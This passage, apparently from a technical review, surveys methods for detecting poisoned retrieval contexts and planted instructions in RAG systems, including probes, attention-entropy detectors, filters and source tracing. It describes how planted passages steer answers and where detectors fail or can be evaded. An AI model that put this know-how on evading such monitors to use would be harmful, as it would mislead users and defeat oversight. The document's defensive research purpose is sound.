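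The type of output may also explain the disagreement. A short answer has room for only one name, and most of its tokens are predictable once the model has chosen that name. A summary can mention both names, hedge or omit the point, so there are more choices for the model to be uncertain about. Levi used both kinds of prompt on the same document sets, so the data to test this explanation may already exist. Publishing the average TokenSAR for clean and attacked sets under each prompt, with one, two and three planted documents, would settle much of the dispute.

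For now, a defender should watch for both increases and decreases in entropy. According to *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026), refusals have low entropy, just like confident correct answers. A planted instruction to refuse could make the output look unusually certain.

### Certainty can hide a conflict

Even where conflict between documents lowers a model's certainty on average, the model can still be nearly certain of individual answers. In *When Evidence Conflicts*, Qwen3-8B read two pages that disagreed about whether exercise lowers cholesterol. It answered yes when the correct page came first and no when the pages were reversed, each time with a probability of almost 1. Running both orders reveals the problem, and across the six models tested, between 11.4% and 25.2% of answers changed with the order. For a larger set of documents, a defender could summarize them in a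 few shuffled orders and check whether the main claims stay the same.

The average drop in probability also differed between models. With the correct page first, it was less than one percentage point for Qwen3-8B and more than ten for the newer Qwen3.5-9B, so a threshold chosen for one model could be useless for another.

All of this can happen without an attacker. The health pages came from ordinary web collections. A 2025 study by Liu and others, cited in the ConflictScore paper, found that retrieval returns contradictory evidence for a quarter of open-domain questions, even when the question is unambiguous.

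Combining signals can help predict which answers are confidently wrong. The same health study trained a small classifier to do this from the answer's probabilities and embeddings of the question and documents. When the model was given only an incorrect document, the classifier had an AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.48 for the answer's probability alone. But it was trained on labelled examples with the same arrangement of documents as the test cases, and in practice a defender doesn't know which arrangement they are facing. A version trained with a large drop in confidence as a substitute label had an AUC of only 0.46.

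### Asking the model how sure it is

Users without token probabilities can ask the model to rate its own confidence, which takes little extra work. *NOVA* (2026) found that adding false documents to sound ones left models' ratings about the same, even though the models made more mistakes. Adding merely irrelevant documents raised the ratings.

*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) reports that the model gave 95% of its answers the top rating of 5 on a clean collection of building regulations, but 75% on a poisoned one. On the poisoned collection, the ratings no longer separated right answers from wrong ones (AUC 0.49), and only 61.6% of the answers rated 5 were correct, compared with 91.4% on the clean collection. Unusually many low ratings might therefore suggest a problem with a collection, but a high rating is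 weak evidence that any single answer is correct.

Assertive wording was no better a guide to correctness. In the same study, wrong answers sounded at least as certain as right ones, though there were only 16 wrong answers.

A stricter confidence threshold may not prevent errors when the input contains planted text. *Too Fast to Doubt?* (2026) tested models that choose an action without reasoning first. The average gap between their confidence and their accuracy was below 4 percentage points without planted text and between 6.9 and 52.8 points with it. Raising the threshold excluded more decisions but didn't reliably remove the errors, and sometimes the remaining decisions were wrong more often.

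### What embeddings miss

Embedding distance avoids the dispute over certainty because it measures what the summary is about. It is weak at detecting a small false claim in an otherwise normal summary.

The embedding model that Levi used averages the vectors of all the tokens in a text. In a 200-token summary, a false sentence of 10 tokens would make up 5% of that average. If its token vectors were 1.0 away from those they replaced, the summary's vector would move by about 0.05, ignoring any effect on the surrounding words. In the example from the previous section, clean summaries were 0.30 from the centre on average and the limit was 0.365. A typical summary would therefore stay within the limit even if the false sentence moved it directly away from the centre.

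Comparing the summary with the clean summaries sentence by sentence prevents this dilution. But two sentences can have similar embeddings and opposite meanings, for example "the drug reduces deaths" and "the drug does not reduce deaths". Changing one digit in a height or a dose may hardly change the embedding.

An entailment model is better suited to such cases because it can label two sentences as contradictory. Checking a ten-sentence summary against ten clean summaries of the same length takes 1,000 comparisons, which takes little compute with a small model. This check would catch "the highest mountain is Fuji" if the clean summaries name Everest, but it would miss a false claim about something they never mention, such as an invented hot-dog-eating contest.

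## Reading the model's internal activations

A summary can read like a consensus even when the model's activations contain evidence that its sources disagree. Yang and colleagues trained probes (small classifiers) on these activations to distinguish conflicting documents from consistent ones. For most of their six conflict types, the probes reached an AUC above 0.85 in the middle to late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, before the model generated any text.

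A detector based on activations could therefore flag a problem before anyone reads the summary, and it wouldn't depend on whether the model sounds certain. But it is hard to know what a probe has learned, because it uses whatever separates its two groups of training examples, which may be the documents' length or writing style.

### How to build a probe

A probe learns from examples with the property and examples without it. The two groups should otherwise be alike, so researchers often make them in pairs. Yang and colleagues paired each of their 5,781 conflicts with a consistent version that has the same question but only some of the documents. For the Peter Cusack example, the consistent version includes pages about only one of the men. For the school day example, it includes only sources that take the same side, and for misinformation, it includes only the correct evidence.

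The builder then chooses which token's vector to use. The model reads from left to right, so the vector for a token in the first document can't reflect a contradiction in the fifth. The last token of the prompt comes after all the documents, so most of the studies in this section use its vector.

The best layer is hard to guess, so the usual approach is to train a separate probe at each one. For Llama-3.1-8B that means 32 probes, each reading 4,096 numbers. The standard probe is a logistic regression:

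$$P(\text{conflict}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here $h$ is the activation vector, $w$ is a list of weights of the same length, and $b$ is a constant. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. For example, suppose $h$ and $w$ have only three numbers each, where $h$ is (0.5, −1.2, 2.0), $w$ is (1.0, 0.5, 0.8) and $b$ is −0.5. The weighted sum is 0.5 − 0.6 + 1.6 = 1.5, adding $b$ gives 1.0, and the formula turns that into a probability of 0.73. The weights define a direction in activation space, and the score depends on how far a vector lies along it.

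The last step is to score examples that the probe hasn't trained on. This is especially important here because a probe with 4,096 weights can separate a few hundred training examples perfectly even if the labels are random. Yang and colleagues trained the probe on four fifths of the cases, tested it on the remaining fifth, and rotated until every case had been in the test group. For misinformation, each round had about 1,606 training and 402 test examples.

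Both members of a pair should stay on the same side of the train-test split. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, Yen (2026) found that when pairs were split at random, a probe at an early layer was right only 24.4% of the time. This was far below the 50% expected by chance because each test example was nearly a copy of a training example with the opposite label. Keeping pairs together raised the figure to 56%. Yang and colleagues don't say whether they kept pairs together, but separating them would more likely have lowered their scores than raised them.

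### Where conflicts show up

The probes detected some types of conflict in earlier layers than others. Scores peaked earliest for temporal and ambiguity conflicts, which Yang and colleagues attribute to explicit markers such as dates. The probes detected inferential and misinformation conflicts in later layers, perhaps because these require reasoning or world knowledge. Scores for granularity conflicts dipped in the middle layers and then recovered, while scores for perspective conflicts peaked in the middle layers and then fell. GPT-OSS-20B, which has a different design, showed similar trends. A detector that used only one layer would therefore be weaker than necessary on some types of conflict.

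The average also combines very different results for explicit and implicit conflicts. Half of the perspective cases come from Perspectrum, where the documents openly affirm or deny the same claim, and the probes separated these well at every layer. The other half come from AllSides, a website that collects news articles from the left, centre and right. Those articles disagree through what they emphasise and leave out, and the probes scored close to chance on them. Implicit disagreement is likely to be common when summarising news.

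Yang and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in the activations lies along its ten strongest directions. Compared with their consistent counterparts, temporal conflicts were more concentrated in those directions, while ambiguity and granularity conflicts were more spread out. A single "conflict direction" covering every type therefore seems unlikely. Identifying the type of conflict, rather than only detecting one, requires a probe with several outputs. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026) builds one for models that process images, with four outputs: no conflict, image against text, image against the model's prior knowledge, and text against prior knowledge.

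The probes may succeed partly because of context length. Temporal cases contain 2.26 documents on average and ambiguity cases 2.94, so keeping only one date or one person often leaves a single document. A probe could then identify conflicts just by detecting that the context has more than one document. This shortcut would work best for these two types, which are also the ones that appear earliest in the network. However, the AllSides twins also lost articles and the probes still failed there, which is evidence that length is not the whole explanation. Replacing each removed document with a consistent one of similar length would show whether the probes rely on length.

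Probes for conflict between a document and the model's memory are older. In *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) first asked Llama3-8B questions without any documents to find which answers it had memorized. They then gave it evidence for either the memorized answer or a different one, and trained probes on the last token's activations to detect the conflict. The probes did no better than chance in the early layers, but their accuracy began to rise around layer 8 and peaked at about 90% at layer 14. A second set of probes, which predicted whether the model would answer from the document or from memory, peaked at layer 16. This suggests that the model represents the conflict slightly before it selects an answer.

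This kind of probe could flag five Fuji pages that agree with one another, provided the model has already stored the correct fact about Everest. The probe can't determine whether the documents or the model's memory is correct, so a system that acts on its output has to assume one of them is. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) applies a probe to each retrieved statement and marks the conflicting ones so that the model gives them more weight. This is sensible when the documents correct an outdated memory, but it would also increase the Fuji page's influence on the model's answer.

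### Why a high AUC can mislead

Yen gave Qwen2.5-7B short biographies in which one year was wrong and told it to split them into single claims and correct any errors. The model sometimes restored the true year and sometimes copied the false one. Yen then tested whether a probe trained on a standard dataset of context-memory conflicts, which Zhao and colleagues had used for their main results, could tell the restored years from the copied ones. At the last layer, the probe had an AUC of 0.98.

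That result is weak evidence that the probe had found a general signal of conflict, because when two small groups differ in several ways at once, many arbitrary directions will separate them. Yen tried 1,000 random directions at the same layer, and 95% of them had AUCs between 0.09 and 0.91. An AUC of 0.09 is as informative as 0.91, since reversing the scores turns one into the other. After Yen corrected for having tried 21 layers, only the last layer beat the random directions, and even that depended on how Yen drew them.

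The choice of layer could have changed the conclusion. Three layers with good results on the restored and copied years scored 0.98, 0.91 and 0.84, while layer 22 scored 0.53. A common rule is to pick the layer where the probe does best on held-out examples of its original task. In an earlier version of the experiment, applying that rule meant using layer 20, which scored 0.63.

Yen also trained new probes directly on the biography claims. They scored between 0.96 and 1.00 on every comparison, including one that only distinguished two versions of the biographies and did not involve conflict. A small technical error can instead lower a probe's score. On Mistral-7B, the software added the beginning-of-text token twice, and the probe's AUC was 0.53. Correcting the error changed both the chosen layer and the AUC.

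Yen recommends reporting results for every layer, along with random directions, a closely matched control and a probe trained on the target task. These checks take little compute. Yen's random-direction analysis, for example, took about an hour and a half on an ordinary processor.

### RevPRAG

Tan and colleagues built RevPRAG to detect successful attacks rather than conflict. Its positive examples are cases where the system retrieved planted texts and the model gave the attacker's answer, and its negative examples are cases where the system retrieved accurate texts and the model answered correctly.

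For each case, the detector records the last input token's activations at all layers and stacks them into a grid. It normalises them by subtracting the dataset mean and dividing by the standard deviation, so that activations with a large scale don't dominate. A neural network based on ResNet18, a design for recognising images, then converts the grid into an embedding. Treating the grid as an image lets the network use patterns that span several layers, which a probe on one layer can't do.

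Training uses three cases at a time: an anchor $x_a$, a second case $x_p$ with the same label, and a third case $x_n$ with the other label. The network tries to reduce the loss

$$L = \max\bigl(\text{Dist}(x_a, x_p) - \text{Dist}(x_a, x_n) + m,\; 0\bigr)$$

where the distances are between embeddings and $m$ is a fixed margin. Suppose the margin is 1, the matching case is 1.0 away from the anchor and the other case is 1.5 away. The loss is 1.0 − 1.5 + 1 = 0.5, so training pulls the first closer and pushes the second away. Once the second is at least 1 further from the anchor than the first, the loss is 0.

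The detector classifies a new case by finding the nearest embedding among a set of labelled support examples (100 by default) and copying its label. An adjustable threshold would require deriving a score, for example by comparing the distances to the nearest clean and nearest attacked examples.

Tan and colleagues took 3,000 questions from each of three datasets, half for clean cases and half for attacks. They used 70% for training, 20% for testing and 10% for the support set. The table gives the true positive rate followed by the false positive rate.

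| Model | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL 1.5B | 98.2% / 0.6% | 97.2% / 1.6% | 98.8% / 0.7% |
| Llama2-7B | 99.4% / 0.6% | 98.5% / 6.1% | 98.9% / 1.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 98.5% / 1.9% | 97.7% / 2.2% | 99.9% / 0.1% |
| Llama3-8B | 98.6% / 0.9% | 97.3% / 1.7% | 97.8% / 1.1% |
| Llama2-13B | 98.9% / 1.9% | 97.0% / 7.0% | 99.3% / 2.5% |

The results held for two other ways of generating planted texts and for four different retrievers, though the false positive rate rose as high as 7.5% with some retrievers. Checking a case takes about two milliseconds once the activations are available.

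Most of the questions have short factual answers, which makes the results hard to apply to summaries. Tan and colleagues therefore also tested RevPRAG on 3,000 open-ended questions, such as "how to make relationship last?" They counted an attack as successful if the model's response was similar enough to the one the attacker intended. Across four models, RevPRAG caught between 98.2% and 99.5% of successful attacks, with false positive rates between 0.1% and 3.3%. This is encouraging, but the standard prompt was to answer "briefly and clearly", and one response to one question is much simpler than a summary covering twenty claims.

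The models are also old and small. GPT2-XL, the default in these experiments, dates from 2019, and the largest model has 13 billion parameters. The method may well work on current models, but it would need new training data for each one.

### Why the re-test went worse

Ren and colleagues compared RevPRAG with their own attention-based detector. They replaced two of five retrieved documents with planted ones and counted every such set as attacked, whether or not the model gave the attacker's answer. RevPRAG's AUC was 0.753 on 2Wiki, 0.713 on HotpotQA and 0.741 on MuSiQue, another dataset of questions that need several documents.

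The choice of questions can't be the main reason, because both studies used HotpotQA. The proportion of planted documents doesn't explain much by itself either. Tan and colleagues usually let all five retrieved texts be planted, but with two out of five they still caught between 97.1% and 99.5% of successful attacks.

The labels are a more likely cause. RevPRAG's training data leaves out planted texts that failed to change the answer and sound documents from which the model answered wrongly. Both cases occur in the re-test and will occur in practice. For example, a search may find only half of the evidence, so the model guesses. Nobody has attacked the system, but the case doesn't resemble the clean training examples, which all ended in a correct answer. RevPRAG has no label for "neither", so it must classify the case as clean or attacked.

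Ren and colleagues' figures offer a hint that this is what happened. They also report F1, a score that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. If they calculated both measures from RevPRAG's yes-or-no labels, with equal numbers of attacked and clean sets, then the AUC is simply (1 + TPR − FPR)/2, where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Only one pair of rates then fits each dataset:

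| Dataset | AUC | F1 | Implied true positive rate | Implied false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2Wiki | 0.753 | 0.790 | 93% | 42% |
| HotpotQA | 0.713 | 0.756 | 89% | 46% |
| MuSiQue | 0.741 | 0.777 | 90% | 42% |

On this reading, RevPRAG caught about nine in ten attacks but also flagged more than four in ten clean sets. We would expect this if it treats any case where the model isn't answering correctly from good evidence as an attack. The calculation would be wrong if Ren and colleagues computed the AUC from a continuous score, such as a distance.

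The planted texts in the re-test may also have been harder to recognise. Kumar and Sahaym found that they were only somewhat longer than the clean documents, while PoisonedRAG's original passages are far shorter. If Tan and colleagues kept that original length, their planted contexts would have looked quite different from their clean ones.

The re-test may also have been unfair to RevPRAG. Ren and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and they give no details of how they retrained RevPRAG. A version trained on every set with planted documents, including failed attacks, might do much better. Still, a real defender can't remove the difficult cases in advance, so the 98% figure is a poor guide to how well RevPRAG would work in practice.

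### Probes for planted instructions

The probes described so far were trained on false content. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) studies planted instructions that tell an assistant to save a false memory about its user. The aim is similar to that of the "Summarize with AI" buttons, but here the instruction is in the document itself.

For the probes, the team took 125 documents and made two attacked versions of each, one with the instruction at the end and one with it at a random position. They averaged the activations of the tokens in the user's query, which came after the document, and trained ten kinds of probe on each of six open models. AUCs ranged from 0.826 to 0.990, and the best probe for each model scored at least 0.947. Combining four layers usually helped. When a probe trained on instructions at the end of the document was tested on instructions elsewhere,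 the AUC changed by less than 0.005.

GPT-OSS-20B never saved the false memory in this test, yet the best probe still separated attacked documents from clean ones with an AUC of 0.986. So a probe can detect an attack that fails, whereas RevPRAG is trained to detect attacks that succeed. A defender might want to catch failed attacks too, so that the document can be removed before another model reads it. But this result also means that the probe responds to the presence of the planted text rather than to whether the attack succeeds.

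That text could be recognisable simply because every attacked document had something added to it and the clean ones did not. The team reports no control in which they added a harmless note, such as a request to subscribe to a newsletter, and no test on a different attack, so the probes might be detecting either an attempt to write to memory or a sudden change of subject.

Moving a probe from one model to another is difficult because each model arranges its activations differently. Pulipaka and colleagues first projected both models' activations onto their main directions of variation, but the transferred probes scored between 0.48 and 0.54, no better than guessing. They then used orthogonal Procrustes alignment, which finds the rotation or reflection that best matches one set of vectors to another. This raised the scores to between 0.74 and 0.85, close to the 0.77 to 0.88 that similar probes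 scored on the models they were trained on.

Pulipaka and colleagues conclude that a probe could protect a second model without being retrained. In practice this saves only a modest amount of work, because calculating the rotation requires activations from both models for matching inputs. A defender who already has labelled attacks to run through the second model could train a new probe on that model's activations.

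A detector could fail much more badly on a new attack. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes a detector that monitors an agent's memory recall rather than its activations. Its AUC was 1.000 on six models and 0.000 on a seventh. On the seventh, the attack reached the agent through retrieved documents instead of memory, so the detector gave successful attacks lower scores than harmless sessions.

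### Reading a reranker instead

A user of a closed model can't read its activations but may control another model in the system, such as the reranker that selects passages for the context. In *Defending RAG Against Knowledge Poisoning Using Cross-Encoder Activation Signals*, Moradi, Noughabi and colleagues (2026) read the activations of a cross-encoder, a reranker that processes the question and a passage together. Any model, including a closed one, can then write the summary.

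Moradi and colleagues' system, CEG-RAG, uses multi-instance learning, which trains on groups of items and labels a group positive if at least one member is. This suits retrieval because one planted passage is enough to contaminate a context. The detector classifies the whole set of retrieved passages and identifies the suspicious ones, which the system replaces before the main model answers. Across three question sets, it detected more than 85% of poisoned contexts and located more than 88.4% of suspicious passages. Moradi and colleagues describe its false positive rates as very low. It reduced the attack's success rate by 88.74% on average.

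Finding the planted passage is a practical advantage over RevPRAG, which only labels the case as a whole. But a cross-encoder normally processes one passage at a time, so its activations for the Fuji page contain nothing about the four Everest pages. A detector using those activations has to rely on signs in the passage itself or in how the passage relates to the question. PoisonedRAG's texts may be easy to detect this way, since one version of the attack copies the question into the passage to get it retrieved. This clue would be weaker when someone asks for a summary of their inbox, because there is no specific question for a planted email to match.

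### Conflict, falsehood or style?

A probe that separates planted documents from clean ones could be responding to several things. It might detect that the documents disagree, that one is false, or that a language model wrote it. Existing tests rarely distinguish these, because a planted document usually has all three properties. Four kinds of test set would help:

| Test set | A conflict detector | A falsehood detector | A style detector |
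|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written pages that honestly disagree | Alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| Human-written pages, one of which is false | Alarm | Alarm | No alarm |
| Machine-written pages that repeat one falsehood | No alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| Machine-written pages that are accurate and agree | No alarm | No alarm | Alarm |

RevPRAG probably doesn't detect conflict between documents, since it worked about as well when all five texts were planted, and so didn't disagree, as when only one was. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) tested two detectors that do depend on disagreement, which they measure as contrast within the retrieved set. Their AUC fell from 0.999 with one planted document to 0.46 with five.

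RevPRAG doesn't seem to detect conflict with the model's memory, though this is a better candidate because such conflict would remain when all five texts are planted. GPT2-XL is small and old, so it presumably knows few of the answers to HotpotQA's questions. Yet RevPRAG did not do clearly worse on GPT2-XL than on Llama3-8B, as it should have if it relied on memory.

Tan and colleagues' comparisons suggest that the wording of the texts may be enough to detect attacks. One baseline, a classifier based on the small language model RoBERTa, judges the retrieved text without access to the answering model's activations. On HotpotQA it caught 95.6% of attacks with 1.8% false positives, almost the same as the 97.3% and 1.7% of RevPRAG, their activation-based detector, with Llama3-8B. On Natural Questions it had more false positives, 6.3% against RevPRAG's 0.9%. RoBERTa is unlikely to know most of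 the correct answers, so it probably relied on how the planted texts were written.

One of their robustness tests doesn't rule this out, because a style detector would pass it easily. They had GPT-4o add spelling and grammar mistakes to half of the clean texts, and RevPRAG did about as well as before. But they left the planted texts unchanged, on the grounds that attackers write carefully, so the mistakes made the two groups less alike. The results for GARAG, an attack that makes small changes to existing documents, are better evidence that RevPRAG isn't just separating human prose from machine prose, because those texts aren't fluent machine writing. RevPRAG caught between 96.1% and 97.6% of these attacks, though it could have learned to recognise the changes themselves.

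The same doubt applies to some of the ContextConflict probes. GPT-5 wrote the conflicting evidence for many of the misinformation and inferential cases, and the consistent versions of those cases omit that evidence. Yang and colleagues told GPT-5 to match the style of the original evidence in the misinformation cases and checked a sample for consistency. This reduces the problem but may not remove it.

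A style detector can be useful while attackers all use similar tools. When honest people use them too, the detector would wrongly flag accurate documents, such as a company's AI-drafted product manual. It would also miss a lie that somebody wrote without AI, like Germain's hot-dog article.

A detector might also use repetition as a shortcut, because five planted texts all push the same answer, whereas five ordinary search results usually cover different points. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, with a detector that looks for influential words recurring across documents. It uses gradients rather than activations to measure how much each word affects the model's prediction. Its false positive rate was 13% on ordinary clean sets and 39% on 17 sets in which at least three genuine passages supported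 the same answer. Nobody has published the equivalent test for RevPRAG, though it would only require running RevPRAG on questions that many reliable pages answer in the same way.

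## Reading which documents the model attends to

If one planted page overrides four others in a summary, it should influence the output more than they do, and the model's attention weights may show this. They may also show which page is responsible, which most probes can't do. For example, if a model reads four Everest pages and one Fuji page and answers "Mount Fuji", the Fuji page should get most of the attention while the model writes those words.

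Both steps of this argument can fail. Attention weights describe how the model mixes information between tokens, which is only a rough guide to what caused the output. A legitimate page can also dominate an answer, for instance because it is the only one with the relevant information.

### Entropy across documents

Ren and colleagues built a detector on this idea and called it D-SCAN, for Document-level Signal Collapse Analysis. It starts from attention density, the total weight a document collects divided by its length in tokens. It then converts the densities into shares that add up to 1 and computes their entropy:

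$$H_{doc} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \hat{w}_k \ln \hat{w}_k, \qquad \hat{w}_k = \frac{\text{density}_k}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} \text{density}_i}$$

where $K$ is the number of documents and $\hat{w}_k$ is the share of document $k$. Five equal shares give 1.61 nats (the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural), which is the maximum for five documents. If one document has a share of 0.6 and the other four have 0.1 each, the entropy is 1.23. Ren and colleagues found lower entropy when two of the five documents were planted, and call this "attention collapse".

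The entropy depends on how many planted pages share the attention. Suppose two planted Fuji pages get 0.3 each and three Everest pages split the remaining 0.4. The planted pages together get as much attention as the single planted page did, but the entropy is 1.53. If all five pages are planted and get equal attention, the entropy is 1.61 again, the same as for a clean set with evenly spread attention.

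D-SCAN combines several such measures, including the entropy, variance and density of attention, calculated across both documents and individual tokens. A linear classifier, trained on labelled examples of attacked and clean document sets, turns them into one score. Unlike Levi's outlier test, it therefore needs examples of attacks.

### How well D-SCAN works

Ren and colleagues tested D-SCAN with Llama-3.1-8B on three sets of questions that need evidence from several documents. For each question, they retrieved five passages from English Wikipedia, then replaced two with PoisonedRAG texts to make the attacked version. Llama answered every question ten times, and the main results use the attention from all ten answers. The table gives the AUC followed by F1.

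| Detector | 2Wiki | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-SCAN, ten answers | 0.934 / 0.858 | 0.833 / 0.778 | 0.906 / 0.836 |
| D-SCAN, one answer | 0.874 / 0.798 | 0.801 / 0.742 | 0.881 / 0.799 |
| D-SCAN without document measures | 0.810 / 0.733 | 0.798 / 0.725 | 0.860 / 0.783 |
| D-SCAN without token measures | 0.862 / 0.788 | 0.746 / 0.687 | 0.867 / 0.791 |
| ReDeEP, a detector of unsupported answers | 0.840 / 0.747 | 0.795 / 0.709 | 0.767 / 0.717 |
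| Qwen2.5-7B, asked directly | 0.854 / 0.851 | 0.788 / 0.759 | 0.850 / 0.831 |

The one-answer results matter most in practice, because a system that answers each question once already computes the attention weights. Generating ten answers takes roughly ten times as much computation and raises the AUC by 0.02 to 0.06.

Ren and colleagues also tried four general-purpose models as detectors, without training them for the task. Surprisingly, one of them, the small Qwen2.5-7B (last row), had nearly the same F1 as D-SCAN with ten answers and a higher F1 than D-SCAN with one. Its AUC is lower, but that comparison is unfair if Qwen2.5-7B replied only yes or no, because D-SCAN's graded score can benefit from every possible threshold. However, nobody could have known in advance which of the four would do best.

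The other three did much worse on 2Wiki, with AUCs of 0.73 for Qwen2.5-14B, 0.57 for Qwen3-30B and 0.54 for Llama-3.1-8B. If the models gave yes-or-no verdicts, the calculation applied earlier to RevPRAG's scores shows that Qwen3-30B flagged about 99% of the attacked sets but also 85% of the clean ones, and Llama-3.1-8B flagged nearly everything. Ren and colleagues suggest that larger models accept retrieved text too readily, but that explanation fits only Qwen2.5-14B, which caught just 61% of attacks. A better prompt might have changed the ranking, and there is no comparison with a current model.

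Ren and colleagues also ran an ablation, removing one group of measures at a time. The token measures and the document measures seem about equally useful, since removing either group lowered the AUC by almost the same amount on average over the three question sets (0.066 and 0.068). Ren and colleagues conclude that attention across documents is the dominant signal. That holds for 2Wiki, but on HotpotQA the AUC fell by 0.087 without the token measures and by only 0.035 without the document measures.

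D-SCAN still detected attacks that failed to produce the attacker's answer, though it did better on those that succeeded. The planted pages in the failed attacks also attracted unusual attention, so the detector may be responding to something other than their influence on the answer, such as how directly they address the question.

D-SCAN's developers say that it can locate the planted document as well as detect that one is present. They show that planted documents received more attention on average, but they don't report how often a planted document received the most.

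### A game that measures stealth

Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2026), in *Through the Stealth Lens*, study how hard an attack is to detect. They define stealth with a three-player game. An arbiter picks a question and retrieves a set of passages. The attacker, who knows the whole system, writes passages to plant in the set, up to an agreed fraction of it, and the arbiter makes a second set that includes them. The defender then receives both sets in random order and guesses which one the attacker corrupted.

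A defender who guesses at random wins half the time, so the defender's advantage is

$$\text{Adv} = \left| P(\text{defender wins}) - \tfrac{1}{2} \right|$$

An attack is $\tau$-stealthy if no defender with a realistic amount of computing power has an advantage above $\tau$. One defender that wins often is therefore enough to show that an attack isn't stealthy, but a defender that loses proves little, because a better one might exist.

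The defender that Choudhary and colleagues propose picks the set with the more uneven attention. It measures this with the Normalized Passage Attention Score (NPAS):

$$\text{NPAS}_t = 100 \times \frac{s_t}{\sum_{u=1}^{k} s_u}$$

Here $k$ is the number of passages, and $s_t$ is the attention from the whole answer to the most-attended tokens of passage $t$, averaged over the model's layers. The defender can count the top 5 tokens, the top 10 or all of them. Counting only a few can help because attention tends to concentrate on a handful of words. In one example, the question was how many of the six planned central towers of Barcelona's Sagrada Família were complete. The correct answer was five, but a planted passage contained the false answer three. The tokens "3", "of" and "6" in that passage received more attention than many of the clean passages did in total.

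With one planted passage among ten, this defender won 78% of the time on average, an advantage of 0.28 over random guessing. The win rate ranged from 41% to 99% depending on the model, the questions, the attack and the number of tokens counted. These results cover only attacks that had fooled the undefended system. The game is also easier than real detection, because the defender sees a clean set for the same question and knows that exactly one of the two sets is corrupted.

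Passage length may explain part of this success. To imitate a strong attacker, Choudhary and colleagues repeated the false text within each PoisonedRAG passage, which made these passages about 390 characters long, compared with about 190 for clean ones. Longer passages tend to score higher when all tokens are counted, because the score is then a plain sum. Averaged over four models and three question sets, the defender won 82% of games against this attack when it counted all tokens and 67% when it counted the top five. Against planted instructions, which were no longer than the clean passages, it won 81% when it counted all tokens and 86% when it counted the top five. This pattern suggests that length contributes to the results, although Choudhary and colleagues say that it doesn't account for them.

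### The Attention-Variance Filter

The same score can be used to remove passages as well as to flag sets. The Attention-Variance Filter first reorders the passages by the attention they receive, to reduce the effect of position. It then computes the variance of their NPAS values. If the variance is above a threshold, the filter removes the passage with the highest NPAS and repeats the calculation. It stops when the variance falls below the threshold or when it has removed as many passages as the attacker could have planted.

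Choudhary and colleagues set the variance threshold at 26.2, which is one standard deviation above the mean variance for clean sets from one dataset. Suppose one of ten passages scores 28 and the other nine score 8 each. The variance is (18² + 9 × 2²)/10 = 36, so the filter removes the high-scoring passage. If that passage scored 22 instead and the other nine split the remaining 78 equally, the variance would be 16 and the filter would keep it. When the other nine passages score the same, the filter removes a high-scoring passage only if it receives more than about a quarter of the attention.

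The main comparison is with Certified Robust RAG, a defence that has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. The table shows results on multiple-choice news questions, averaged over the models tested. Attack success is the share of answers that contained the attacker's target.

| Defence | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
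| Attention-Variance Filter | 59.3% | 55.7% | 6.6% |
| Certified Robust RAG, keyword version | 56.0% | 53.9% | 6.1% |
| Certified Robust RAG, decoding version | 50.3% | 47.1% | 7.6% |
| None | 61.4% | 44.4% | Up to 63.0% |

The abstract reports accuracy up to about 20 points higher than other defences, a figure that comes from Mistral-7B facing planted instructions. On average, the gain over the keyword version under attack is less than two points, and with Llama-3.1-8B facing PoisonedRAG the filter did far worse (about 36% against 58%). The filter's clearer advantage is that it needs less computation, since it doesn't require a separate answer for every passage. It also suits questions that require several passages, which a model can't answer from one passage at a time.

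Among attacks that fooled the undefended system, the filter removed the planted passage 86% of the time on average. It also removed a passage from 24% of clean sets. Choudhary and colleagues accept this because losing one good passage out of ten rarely changes the answer. The same rate would be a serious problem for an alarm that sends each flagged set to a person. Attacks designed to evade the filter succeeded up to 35% of the time, but required a lot of computation for each question.

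### Tracing a bad output to its source

Attention is easier to use when an output is already known to be wrong, because the only task left is to identify the documents responsible. *AttnTrace*, by Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), does this for contexts with dozens of texts. In one test, each HotpotQA question came with 50 retrieved texts, including planted ones from PoisonedRAG, and the method selected the five most likely to be responsible. When the texts were ranked by average attention per token, which is essentially D-SCAN's density, 75% of those selected were correct.

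Wang and colleagues found two reasons for the errors. Most tokens in a text have attention weights that reveal little about the text's influence, so averaging over all of them obscures the few that matter. Planted texts that promote the same answer also divide the model's attention, so the highest weight on any one token fell as the researchers added more of them. The entropy of the five Fuji pages illustrates the same weakness.

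AttnTrace therefore averages attention over only the five most-attended tokens in each text. It also draws 30 random samples, each containing 40% of the texts, and averages each text's scores over the samples. A sample usually contains fewer of the planted texts, so each one stands out more. Together these changes raised the share of correct identifications from 75% to 95% and the running time from about one second to eight.

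The tracing can work on a closed model's output, because a small open model can process the context and the finished text. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini review a research paper of 18,350 words that contained a hidden instruction to write a positive review, and the review strongly recommended acceptance. When Llama-3.1-8B traced the review back to the paper, the passage containing the hidden instruction scored highest. For answers that GPT-5 wrote from poisoned contexts, the same small model ranked 97% of the planted texts in its top five.

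These results don't show that attention can be used to detect whether any document is untrustworthy. AttnTrace always returns its top-ranked documents, even when all the documents are trustworthy. Given an accurate summary, it would return the documents that the summary relied on most.

Gradients, like attention, can help identify the text behind an attack. The gradient-based detector by Chen and colleagues returns the influential words that recur across documents. These words included part of the attacker's answer in about 90% of attacked cases on two of the three question sets, and in more than 70% on the third, HotpotQA. A person reviewing an alarm could start with those words.

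### Honest reasons for concentrated attention

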